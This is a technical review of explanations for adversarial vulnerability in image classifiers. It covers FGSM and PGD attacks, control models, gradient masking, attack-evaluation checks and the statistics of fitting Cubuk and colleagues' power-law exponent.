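# Control models for testing whether explanations of adversarial vulnerability are universal

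## Adversarial examples and the explanations offered for them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Usually the input is a photograph, and changing each pixel by an amount too small to see, in the right pattern, makes a network misclassify a picture it had recognised, often with high confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the effect in image classifiers and gave it its name. Researchers have since proposed many explanations but have reached no consensus, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) notes in its review of them.

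One way to test an explanation of adversarial vulnerability is to try it on a control model, a comparison model that lacks the supposed cause or is less vulnerable. For example, if a network trained on meaningless labels is as easy to fool as an ordinary one, then an explanation based on what the ordinary network learned about cats and dogs is at best incomplete.

### Logits, margins and perturbation size

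A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and returns one of k classes. A neural network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits h₁, …, hₖ into probabilities pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ).

The logit margin is the gap between the largest and second-largest logits. Under softmax, a margin of Δ makes the top class exp(Δ) times as probable as the runner-up, so a margin of 0.9 means odds of about 2.5 to 1 and a margin of zero means a tie. Some papers measure the margin from the correct class instead. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022), for example, uses the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest of the others. The two definitions can differ only when the classifier is wrong.

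An attacker changes the input slightly by adding a perturbation δ. The perturbation size ε is the largest length δ may have under a chosen norm, which is a rule for measuring the length of a list of numbers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) list the three norms in common use. L₀ counts the changed coordinates, L₂ is ordinary Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate. They acknowledge that none of these matches human judgements of similarity perfectly.

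*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) defines x′ = x + δ as an adversarial example if ‖δ‖ ≤ ε under a chosen norm and f(x′) ≠ f(x), assuming a person would still give x′ the same label as x. In a targeted attack, f(x′) must also equal a wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand.

A value of ε is hard to interpret without its pixel scale and norm. Some papers scale pixels from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so a common setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255 on the first scale and 8 on the second. The size of a perturbation also depends on the norm, so shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of 0.031 in L∞ but about 1.74 in L₂.

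Adversarial error is accuracy on clean inputs minus accuracy on inputs perturbed by at most ε. A classifier that gets 95% of clean images right and 60% of attacked ones has an adversarial error of 35 points. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) instead defines adversarial error as the probability that the classifier errs somewhere within ε of an input. This definition also counts mistakes on clean inputs, so it would give at least 40% here. Measured values under either definition are lower bounds, because an attack can fail on an input where a better attack would have succeeded.

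### Two attacks, and transfer

Both standard attacks use the loss L(x, y), a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct class y a low probability. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input x to raise it, using the gradient ∇ₓL to choose the direction of the change.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step:

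x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Each coordinate moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which is the most that an L∞ limit of ε allows. Under an L₂ limit, the corresponding step is x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂, which moves each coordinate in proportion to its influence on the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

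x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here Π stands for projection, which returns a point that has left the allowed region around the original input to the nearest point inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM as a one-step attempt at the same problem, finding the highest loss within the allowed region. They start PGD from many random points in that region because a deep network's loss can have many separate peaks there.

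An adversarial example transfers when it is made for one model but also fools another, so an attacker does not always need access to the network under attack. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) define transfer from a model f to a model f′ as how often the prediction of f′ changes when perturbations that fool f are added to the inputs. They distinguish transfer within one technique (such as between two neural networks trained on different data) from transfer across techniques (such as from a neural network to a decision tree). Any explanation of adversarial examples has to address transfer, because if the examples were accidents of one training run, there would be little reason for them to fool a second model.

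### A worked attack

A two-class model with three inputs, weights w = (2, −3, 1) and no constant term is small enough to work through by hand. Its score is s = w·x. The logit of class A is s and that of class B is 0, so the model predicts A when s is positive, and the margin is the absolute value of s.

The attack starts from x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.3), whose correct class is A. The score is 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and the model gives A a probability of 0.71. The gradient of the loss is about (−0.58, 0.87, −0.29), with signs (−, +, −), so the attack should lower the first input, raise the second and lower the third.

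| Point | Input | Score | Probability of A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.71 | A |
| One PGD step, α = 0.1 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.57 | A |
| Two PGD steps, or one FGSM step with ε = 0.2 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.1) | −0.3 | 0.43 | B |

With ε = 0.2, a third PGD step would exceed this limit and the projection would undo it. FGSM and PGD end at the same point because the model is linear and its gradient never changes sign. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for such a model, meaning that no other perturbation of the same L∞ size does more damage. Random changes are much less effective, since only one of the eight ways to move each of the three inputs up or down by 0.2 changes the answer.

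The smallest ε for which the attack succeeds is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 0.9 / 6 = 0.15. Success therefore depends on how far ahead the winning class is and how fast a perturbation can reduce that lead. Much of the disagreement over adversarial examples is about which of these two quantities matters, and what makes it small or large in a trained network.

### The explanations

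Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to local linearity in many dimensions, whereas earlier guesses had invoked extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. They argued that designers build networks to behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, and that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear function's output. If the n weights have average size m, an L∞ perturbation of size ε can shift the score by εmn, which grows with n even if ε stays small. If the worked model had 784 inputs, one for each pixel in an MNIST handwritten-digit image, and kept its average weight size of 2 and margin of 0.9, the ε needed would drop from 0.15 to about 0.0006. This calculation assumes that weights and margins stay the same as the number of inputs grows, which may not hold during training. On this account, adversarial examples transfer between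 models because models trained on the same task learn similar weights.

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) attribute adversarial examples to the other quantity, small logit margins. For many inputs the top two logits are nearly tied, which they describe as an inherent uncertainty in the network's predictions, so a slight push can swap them. From this they derive how adversarial error should grow with ε. They also deny that depth or high-dimensional data explains why adversarial examples are so common. This contradicts the previous account, though both treat the network as linear for small perturbations.

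A third proposal attributes adversarial vulnerability to the data rather than the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function g from inputs to real numbers. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·g(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an adversary applies the worst allowed perturbation to every input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Training only for accuracy does not penalize the use of non-robust features, so an attacker can reverse them without changing anything a person would notice. Two networks trained on similar data will learn similar features, so adversarial examples transfer between them. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that vulnerability may also have other causes.

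Sanyal and colleagues attributed adversarial vulnerability partly to memorised label noise. Training sets contain mislabelled items, and a network trained to zero training error fits those too. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", the network learns to answer "dog" for it, and an attacker can cause the same error by slightly changing a similar picture that the network classifies correctly. Their theorem applies to data that fall into small balls of radius ρ, each holding a single class and a sizeable share of the data. If some labels are flipped at random and the training set is large enough, every ball will probably contain a mislabelled example, and every input in those balls is then within 2ρ of an error. This holds for any classifier that fits the training data perfectly, whatever its design. They also name a second cause, which is that standard training favours simple decision boundaries,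 and these may be less robust than more complicated ones.

Research on the inner workings of networks offers another candidate explanation: superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. ("Feature" here means a property that the network represents as a direction in its internal activations, which differs slightly from Ilyas and colleagues' usage.) The directions cannot all be at right angles when they outnumber the dimensions, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed that an attacker could exploit this interference, but hesitated to say how far it accounts for adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the possibility that it is the primary cause. As in the linear account, many small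 effects add up. If fifty unrelated features each change by 0.05 and each overlaps with the target feature by 0.1, the target changes by 0.25. Superposition adds a reason why the irrelevant weights are not zero.

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible inputs that the network assigns to that class with high confidence, usually above 90%. They propose that adversarial examples arise because these sets have far too many dimensions. A region that extends in nearly every direction of image space passes close to almost any image, including images of other classes. In a simplified model where the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, one part of the expected squared distance from a random point to the region is (D − d)/6, which vanishes as d approaches D. This explanation may be circular, because if every image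 lies very near every class's region, adversarial examples exist almost by definition. It would still be necessary to explain why training produces such regions.

Some of these accounts are compatible. Superposition might explain why a network responds to non-robust features, and memorised noise might be one reason that confident regions spread. A test that supports one account therefore need not count against the others.

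### Three claims that "universal" can cover

The weakest claim is that every model has adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues called them "somewhat universal" after finding that examples made for one network also fooled networks with other designs or other training data. The claim is not strictly true, because a classifier that always gives the same answer has no adversarial examples. For every other classifier, it is trivially true unless the perturbation size ε is limited. The claim is therefore informative only for models that do their task reasonably well, and for perturbations too small to change what a person sees.

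Cubuk and colleagues use "universal" for a stronger claim, that vulnerability has the same mathematical form everywhere. They propose that adversarial error at small ε equals A times ε to the power B. The exponent B is supposed to be nearly the same for all models under a given kind of attack, while the prefactor A varies. Two networks can therefore share the form but differ greatly in safety. With B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the error is 5 percentage points if A is 0.5 and half a point if A is 0.05. A shared form is also weak evidence of a shared cause. Suppose each input has a smallest ε at which an attack succeeds. If these thresholds are spread smoothly down to zero, with no gap or thinning out near zero, the error at small ε will rise in proportion to ε, whatever produced the thresholds.

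The third claim is that vulnerability has the same cause everywhere. An explanation is universal in the full sense if this claim holds for it. The claim might fail even within a single network. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks that manipulate non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots peculiar to one set of trained weights. To tell them apart, they run the original and perturbed inputs through a group of networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights. If the group's output hardly changes, they classify the example as a bug. They add that the two kinds probably lie on a continuous spectrum.

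The word "universal" also has two uses that are unrelated to explanations. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) is about single perturbations that fool a network on most images. Mądry and colleagues call PGD a "universal" adversary because they conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better.

A cause can also be sufficient without being universal. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can be vulnerable without it. A control model that has adversarial examples but no superposition would be consistent with their claim, though it would refute the claim that superposition is the cause in every vulnerable network.

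## Choosing control models and measuring them alike

To test an explanation on a control model, a researcher writes the explanation as a prediction about some kind of model, picks a model that lacks the supposed cause, decides how to measure vulnerability, and states which result would refute the explanation. The order matters because almost any explanation can survive a test if its supporters can change the terms afterwards.

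Linear classifiers can serve as a control for the claim that superposition causes adversarial examples in every vulnerable model. A linear classifier computes its logits directly from the inputs, so it has no hidden layer in which to store too many features, and the claim implies that it should resist small perturbations. A researcher might plan to train ten linear classifiers on MNIST digits, attack them with L∞ perturbations of up to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, and count the claim as refuted if the average adversarial error exceeds 10 percentage points. If the average turned out to be 50, a supporter could reply that the weights of the ten classes overlap, and that this overlap is also a kind of superposition. The reply may be right, but it widens the definition of superposition, which makes it a new claim that needs its own control.

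The prediction also has to include the perturbation size, ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that a defence needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. It argues that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Explanations of vulnerability have the same problem, because nearly every classifier is vulnerable if ε has no limit.

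### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

A cause is necessary if vulnerability never occurs without it, and sufficient if it produces vulnerability wherever it occurs. If a control model lacks the cause but is still vulnerable, the cause is not necessary. It may still contribute to vulnerability in models that have it. Some people who have never smoked get lung cancer, so smoking is not necessary for the disease, but it still causes most of the cases among smokers.

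To find out whether a cause is active in ordinary networks, a researcher has to change how much of it the networks contain and keep the rest as constant as possible. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. A kernel machine classifies an input by a weighted comparison with all of its training examples, without learning its own features. It is still vulnerable. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, one type kept only 12.5% accuracy under L∞ perturbations of up to 40/255. A variant called the recursive feature machine learns which input directions matter in repeated rounds, and in one version more rounds made it less robust. So feature learning is not necessary for vulnerability, but it seems to add to it.

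To test whether a cause is sufficient, the researcher runs the opposite experiment and adds the cause to a model that otherwise has little reason to be vulnerable. This is the main use of toy models. A positive result shows that the mechanism can produce adversarial examples, though perhaps only when it is stronger than it ever is in real networks.

A control that lacks the proposed cause and also resists attack is harder to interpret, because almost every control differs from an ordinary network in more than one respect. An adversarially trained network may have less superposition, but it also relies on different features and usually has lower clean accuracy, and any of these differences could be linked to its robustness. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a defence by removing only the component that is supposed to matter, keeping all the incidental changes, and attacking again. The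 same method can be applied to controls.

### The controls and what they remove

| Control model | What it removes | What it leaves in place | Explanations it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Depth, nonlinearity, hidden layers | Natural images, many inputs, small logit margins | Extreme nonlinearity; superposition in hidden layers |
| Adversarially trained network | Much of the vulnerability itself | Architecture, original images and labels | Any cause that should shrink along with vulnerability, such as superposition or perceptual manifolds with too many dimensions |
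| Random-label network | The link between an image and its label | Architecture, natural images, training to a close fit | Non-robust features; memorised label noise, which it increases |
| Untrained network | Everything learned from data | Architecture, number of inputs | Non-robust features, memorised noise and any other product of training |
| Network retrained on altered data | Chosen features, or the labels that went with them | Architecture, training method | Non-robust features |
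| Toy model | Natural data and most rival causes | One mechanism, at a strength the researcher sets | Superposition; effects of dimension |

If a random-label network is vulnerable, that result counts against one explanation and supports another. It shows that non-robust features are not necessary for vulnerability, since no pattern in the images predicts a shuffled label on new data. But the network memorises only noise, so its vulnerability is also expected on Sanyal and colleagues' account. An untrained network can separate the two explanations because it has memorised nothing, but its vulnerability is awkward to measure because it classifies poorly.

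### What to measure

One way to measure a model's vulnerability is to fix ε and report adversarial error. The other is to find, for each image, the smallest perturbation that makes the model err, and report the median. The smallest perturbations give more information, because the share of them below any given ε is the adversarial error at that ε, so sorting them gives the whole curve of error against ε. A single ε can mislead, since one model may do better at small perturbations and another at large ones. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that success rates are highly sensitive to the choice of ε. The area under the curve of accuracy against ε avoids this choice, but they point out that it depends on clean accuracy, which makes it unfair for comparing models whose clean accuracy differs.

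Yadav and colleagues find the smallest successful perturbations by bisection. They start with one ε at which the attack fails and another at which it succeeds, run the attack at the midpoint, and keep the half of the interval that contains the switch from failure to success. Ten rounds narrow the interval about a thousandfold.

Adversarial error, the drop in accuracy under attack, cannot exceed clean accuracy, so a bad classifier can look safe. If an attack cuts one network's accuracy from 95% to 60% and another's from 40% to 20%, the second has the smaller adversarial error, even though the attack overturned 50% of its correct answers and only 37% of the first's. One solution is to attack only images that every model classifies correctly. Yadav and colleagues did this with 388 Fashion-MNIST images (small pictures of clothing) and compared the smallest adversarial perturbations image by image.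 But such images are probably easier than average. This method also doesn't work for an untrained network, which is right on about a tenth of ten-class images by luck. In that case, it makes more sense to count how often the attack changes the answers of both the untrained and the ordinary network, whether or not those answers were right.

A random-label network classifies new images no better than chance, so researchers have to measure it on the images it was trained on. The ordinary network should then be measured on its own training images too, because networks tend to be more confident on examples they have fitted. Cubuk and colleagues instead measured their random-label network on training images and their ordinary MNIST networks on test images. This is enough to show that both are vulnerable, but it makes it harder to compare how vulnerable they are.

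Training code often subtracts the average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the attack acts on the rescaled inputs, a nominal ε of 8/255 is only 2/255 in the original image. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) avoided this by leaving pixels between 0 and 1 and taking all gradients with respect to those values. Scale also affects logits. Multiplying every weight of the linear model in the worked attack by 20 raises its margin from 0.9 to 18 but doesn't change its answers or the smallest successful ε, which is 0.15. Researchers therefore can't compare raw margins from two networks unless they also measure how fast a perturbation reduces them.

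Testing one network on ten thousand images gives good evidence about that network but weak evidence about others of its kind, because the starting weights and the order of the training data also affect the result. A researcher should therefore train several copies of each model from different random seeds and report the spread of results. Durgule used three random seeds, and Yadav and colleagues used ten for their classifiers built on random features.

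### When an attack fails

Measured adversarial error is only a lower bound, so a finding that a control is vulnerable is fairly safe, but a finding that it is robust needs a lot of checking. In either case, comparisons of how vulnerable the control and ordinary networks are may be wrong, because an attack tuned on ordinary networks may work less well on the control. Yadav and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own comparison, but they think it is unlikely to have mattered much because kernel machines should have smooth losses.

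The usual culprit is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients do not help an attacker even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of it. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other one partly. They describe three sources:

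- operations that have no usable derivative, or numerical instability
- randomness in the model, which makes any one gradient unreliable
- very deep computations, in which gradients vanish or explode

Masking can also arise without any defence, because a model is very confident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace this to the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. In a two-class model, the gradient of this loss is the gradient of the logit difference times (1 − p). In the worked attack, (1 − p) was 0.29. With all the weights multiplied by 20, it would be about 0.000000015, and rounding can turn a gradient that small into exactly zero, which leaves FGSM and PGD with no direction to move in. Random-label networks are an obvious place to look for this problem,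 because researchers train them until they fit every label and then attack them on those same images, where they may be close to certain.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack that does not use gradients does better than one that does.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.
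- An attack with no limit on ε still fails on some images.

The last is easy to check, because an L∞ perturbation of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn any image into uniform grey. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks on voting, one network still had 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with ε at 255/255, which lets every pixel take any value and should reduce accuracy to zero. But a model can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example among defences that inject random noise into the network.

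Yadav and colleagues found gradient masking in one of their own model classes, random-feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel machine by passing the input through a fixed layer of random weights. Gradient attacks overstated the robustness of the version based on the Laplacian kernel. It appeared highly robust to them, but its accuracy fell substantially under SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at pairs of points on opposite sides of the input. They attribute the masking to the distribution of the random weights, which includes some extremely large values.

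### Stronger attacks

Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on FGSM alone, because its inventors designed it to demonstrate the linearity of networks, not to be a strong attack. It falls less far short of stronger attacks when ε is very small, where a network is close to linear. PGD is better, but the evaluator still has to choose its step size and number of steps. If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the attack had not finished. A smooth-looking run is not a substitute for this check, because Durgule recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 images per model and found similar loss and gradient curves in adversarially trained networks that differed substantially in robustness.

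Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove most of these choices. It runs four attacks on each image:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that starts at 2ε and halves whenever progress stalls
- the same method on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients

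With z for the logits, y for the correct class and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest logits, the difference of logits ratio is

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales the ratio's numerator and denominator equally, so a model's overconfidence no longer flattens the loss. The ratio needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on two-class toy models.

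AutoAttack counts a model as failing on an image if any of its four attacks succeeds. This matters because different attacks succeed on different images. If one attack succeeds on images 1 to 30 of a hundred and another on images 21 to 50, each has a success rate of 30%, but the model fails on 50 images. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10 percentage points. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 89% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 0% under all four attacks together.

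The software used to run an attack can also change its result. Cinà and colleagues scored 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, the step-adjusting version of PGD that AutoAttack uses scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. The causes included the choice of loss and the number of restarts. Two laboratories that report the same attack may therefore have run quite different tests, so a researcher who wants to compare a control with a published figure for ordinary networks should rerun the attack on both with the same implementation and settings.

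### Planting adversarial examples to check an attack

An attack can fail without producing any warning signs. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) devised a more active check, which plants adversarial examples in a copy of the model and tests whether the attack finds them. The procedure for each test image is as follows.

1. Pick random points near the image, well inside the allowed distance ε, and further points at a distance of exactly ε.
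2. Run all of them through every layer of the network except the last, and leave those layers as they are.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the image and the points near it, and one for the points at distance ε. If the layer cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network.

Every point at distance ε is now an adversarial example by construction, so an adequate attack should succeed on nearly every image. Zimmermann and colleagues require a 95% success rate to pass. They also run a random search with about as many guesses as the attack makes queries. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, either the test is too easy or the attack is poor.

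Of 13 published defence evaluations whose attacks had overestimated robustness, 11 failed a test of whether the attack could find planted examples. In one of these, the attack found a planted example for only 4% of images because a coding mistake let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing the mistake and increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 raised the test score to 100% and reduced the defence's accuracy under attack from about 60% to 1% or less.

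Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One used a sound attack incorrectly, aiming it away from the class the model predicted instead of the correct class, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test cannot detect this error because the modified network always predicts the correct class. For the other evaluation, the planted examples were so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. An attack must therefore pass the test to be trusted, but passing does not guarantee that it is strong enough.

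The procedure suits random-label, untrained and adversarially trained networks because nearly all of them have a linear last layer. An even simpler check is to run the attack code on a linear classifier and compare the result with the exact formula for the smallest successful L∞ perturbation, as in the worked attack. The correct answer for the worked model is 0.15, so code that returns 0.25 is not reliable enough to use on a network.

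### Fitting a scaling exponent

Cubuk and colleagues' claim of a universal form needs one more measurement, the exponent B in the law that adversarial error equals A times ε to the power B. Taking logarithms gives

log(error) = log A + B · log ε

so B is the slope of a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. With X₁ errors at ε₁ and X₂ errors at ε₂, the estimate is

B = ln(X₂ / X₁) / ln(ε₂ / ε₁)

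where an error is an image that the model classifies correctly until the attack changes it.

Suppose an attack on 10,000 images causes 10 errors at one value of ε and 100 errors at ten times that value. Then B = ln 10 / ln 10 = 1. But ten errors is a small number, and another sample of images might have given 7 or 13.

The size of this uncertainty depends on how the two counts are related. If they came from separate sets of images, the variance of ln(X₂/X₁) would be about 1/10 + 1/100 = 0.11. The standard error of B would be √0.11 / ln 10, or 0.14. But the images are the same, and a perturbation allowed at the smaller ε is also allowed at the larger one. With a thorough attack, the 10 errors are therefore among the 100. Given 100 errors at the larger ε, the number that already occur at the smaller one follows a binomial distribution with 100 trials and a probability of about 0.1. The estimated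 share is 0.1, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03. Since B is minus the base-10 logarithm of this share, a small change in the share changes B by 1/(0.1 × ln 10) = 4.3 times as much. The standard error of B is then 0.03 × 4.3 = 0.13. In general,

standard error of B = √(1/X₁ − 1/X₂) / ln(ε₂ / ε₁)

A 95% interval for B therefore runs from about 0.74 to 1.26, which includes both 0.9 and 1.2. With 100 errors at the larger ε, an exponent of 0.9 implies about 13 at the smaller one, and an exponent of 1.2 implies about 6. Comparing two networks is harder because both estimates are uncertain. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.2 if the estimates are independent, so a gap of 0.3 is only one and a half standard errors. Cubuk and colleagues give their exponents without standard errors, so it is hard to tell whether the differences between their models are real. Reducing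 the standard error of one exponent to 0.05 over the same tenfold range would take about 68 errors at the smaller ε and 680 at the larger.

Adding values of ε in between helps less than one might expect. An image that fails at the smallest ε counts again at every larger one, so the points on the plot are not independent, and an ordinary least-squares fit will usually report too small an error. Smallest perturbations make for a cleaner estimate. If m images have smallest successful perturbations tᵢ below some limit ε_max, and the power law holds up to that limit, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

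B = m / Σ ln(ε_max / tᵢ)

with a standard error of B/√m. For 100 errors and B = 1 this is 0.10, a modest improvement on 0.13.

These formulas cover only the sampling error from the choice of images. They leave out differences between training runs and faults in the attack. An attack that misses half of all adversarial examples at both values of ε halves the prefactor A and leaves B unchanged. If it finds all 10 at the smaller ε but only 50 of the 100 at the larger, the estimate of B drops from 1 to 0.7, a shift as large as the gap between 0.9 and 1.2. The range of ε used for the fit can shift B as much, because adversarial error cannot exceed clean accuracy and every curve eventually flattens. A fit that includes the flat part gives too low an exponent, and the flattening starts at a smaller ε for the more vulnerable model.

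## A full test: the power law found in every control model

In 2017 Cubuk and three colleagues at Google Brain tested one explanation on three of the controls described above: linear classifiers, adversarially trained networks and a network trained on shuffled labels. They measured how adversarial error grows with ε in each of these and in the leading image classifiers of the time. They found a power law every time and concluded that small logit margins are the main cause of adversarial examples. The power law probably describes most of these models fairly well, but it is weak evidence for the explanation because almost any classifier would follow it.

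### The measured exponents

The largest models in the study were classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They included NASNet-A, several versions of Inception and ResNet, and two adversarially trained networks. Under FGSM, the scaling exponent B was between 0.9 and 1.1 for all of them when ε was below 0.2 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

For MNIST, Cubuk and colleagues sampled thousands of network designs at random. Some were fully connected, with one to four hidden layers of 30 to 2,000 units, and others were simple convolutional networks. They also shuffled the labels, trained a fully connected network until it fitted every training image, and attacked it on those same images.

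| Model | Attack | Exponent B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet networks, two of them adversarially trained | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Linear, fully connected and convolutional models, MNIST | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| 32-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.99 |
| Fully connected network, shuffled MNIST labels (training images) | FGSM | 1.2 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | FGSM, L₂ version | 1.1 |
| Same network | FGSM | 1.2 |
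| Same network | PGD, 20 steps | 1.3 |
| ImageNet networks | Least-likely-class | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 models | Least-likely-class | 1.8 to 2.5 |

The attack in the last two rows takes one step towards the class with the smallest logit:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y_LL))

Here y_LL is the class that the network ranks as least likely for the clean image. This attack lowers the loss for that class, whereas FGSM raises the loss for the correct class. Cubuk and colleagues tried the attack to see whether anything could change the exponent, and the exponent roughly doubled.

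### From small margins to a power law

The derivation has four steps and uses the L₂ version of FGSM. The logits are numbered from largest to smallest, so h₁ is the logit of the predicted class. Δ₁ⱼ is the gap h₁ − hⱼ, and Δ₁₂ is the logit margin.

The first step treats the network as linear near the input. A small perturbation then changes each logit in proportion to ε:

hⱼ(x′) ≈ hⱼ(x) + ε · Γⱼ(x), where Γ = JᵀJg / ‖Jg‖₂

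J is the table of derivatives of each logit with respect to each input, and g lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Their product Jg is the loss gradient ∇ₓL that FGSM uses. Multiplying the input step by Jᵀ gives the changes in the logits.

The second step finds the ε at which class j catches up with the predicted class. The gap Δ₁ⱼ shrinks at the rate Γⱼ − Γ₁, so it closes when

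ε̂ⱼ = Δ₁ⱼ / (Γⱼ − Γ₁)

The smallest positive ε̂ⱼ is the threshold for that input. In the worked attack, Γ is −3.74 for class A and 0 for class B, so the threshold is 0.9 / 3.74 = 0.24 in L₂, compared with 0.15 in L∞. On the MNIST test images, the formula predicted small measured thresholds well and large ones less well.

In the third step, Cubuk and colleagues use a mean-field approximation, a method from physics, to replace each input's Γ values with averages over the dataset. They also consider only the runner-up class, because it was the first to overtake the predicted class in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with ε below 50. If c is the average rate at which the attack closes the margin Δ₁₂, an attack succeeds when Δ₁₂ ≤ cε, so adversarial error is the share of inputs with margins of at most cε.

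The last step asks how many inputs have margins that small. Suppose the N logits are independent draws from one distribution with density p and cumulative distribution F. The density of the margin is

P(Δ₁₂) = N(N − 1) ∫ F(r)ᴺ⁻² · p(r) · p(r + Δ₁₂) dr

because one logit must lie at r, another at r + Δ₁₂, and the remaining N − 2 below r. As Δ₁₂ goes to zero, the integral approaches a positive constant, so exact ties are no rarer than near ties. The share of inputs with margins below cε is therefore proportional to ε, and the exponent is 1.

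The same calculation covers the other gaps. For the logit ranked j to be Δ below the top one, the j − 2 logits ranked between them must fall within that gap, each with probability proportional to Δ. The density of Δ₁ⱼ near zero is therefore proportional to Δ to the power j − 2. In the networks that Cubuk and colleagues measured, the density of Δ₁₂ was nearly flat near zero, and the densities of the other gaps rose more steeply for lower-ranked classes. For large j, the powers were usually not whole numbers, which they attribute to correlations between logits.

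*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey of the field, lists this account under the name "prediction uncertainty".

### Why the least-likely-class attack differs

The derivation doesn't cover the least-likely-class attack, and Cubuk and colleagues offer no other explanation for its exponent. If the attack succeeded only when the last-ranked class became the top-ranked one, the formula for independent logits would give an exponent of 9 for ten classes, far above the measured 1.8 to 2.5.

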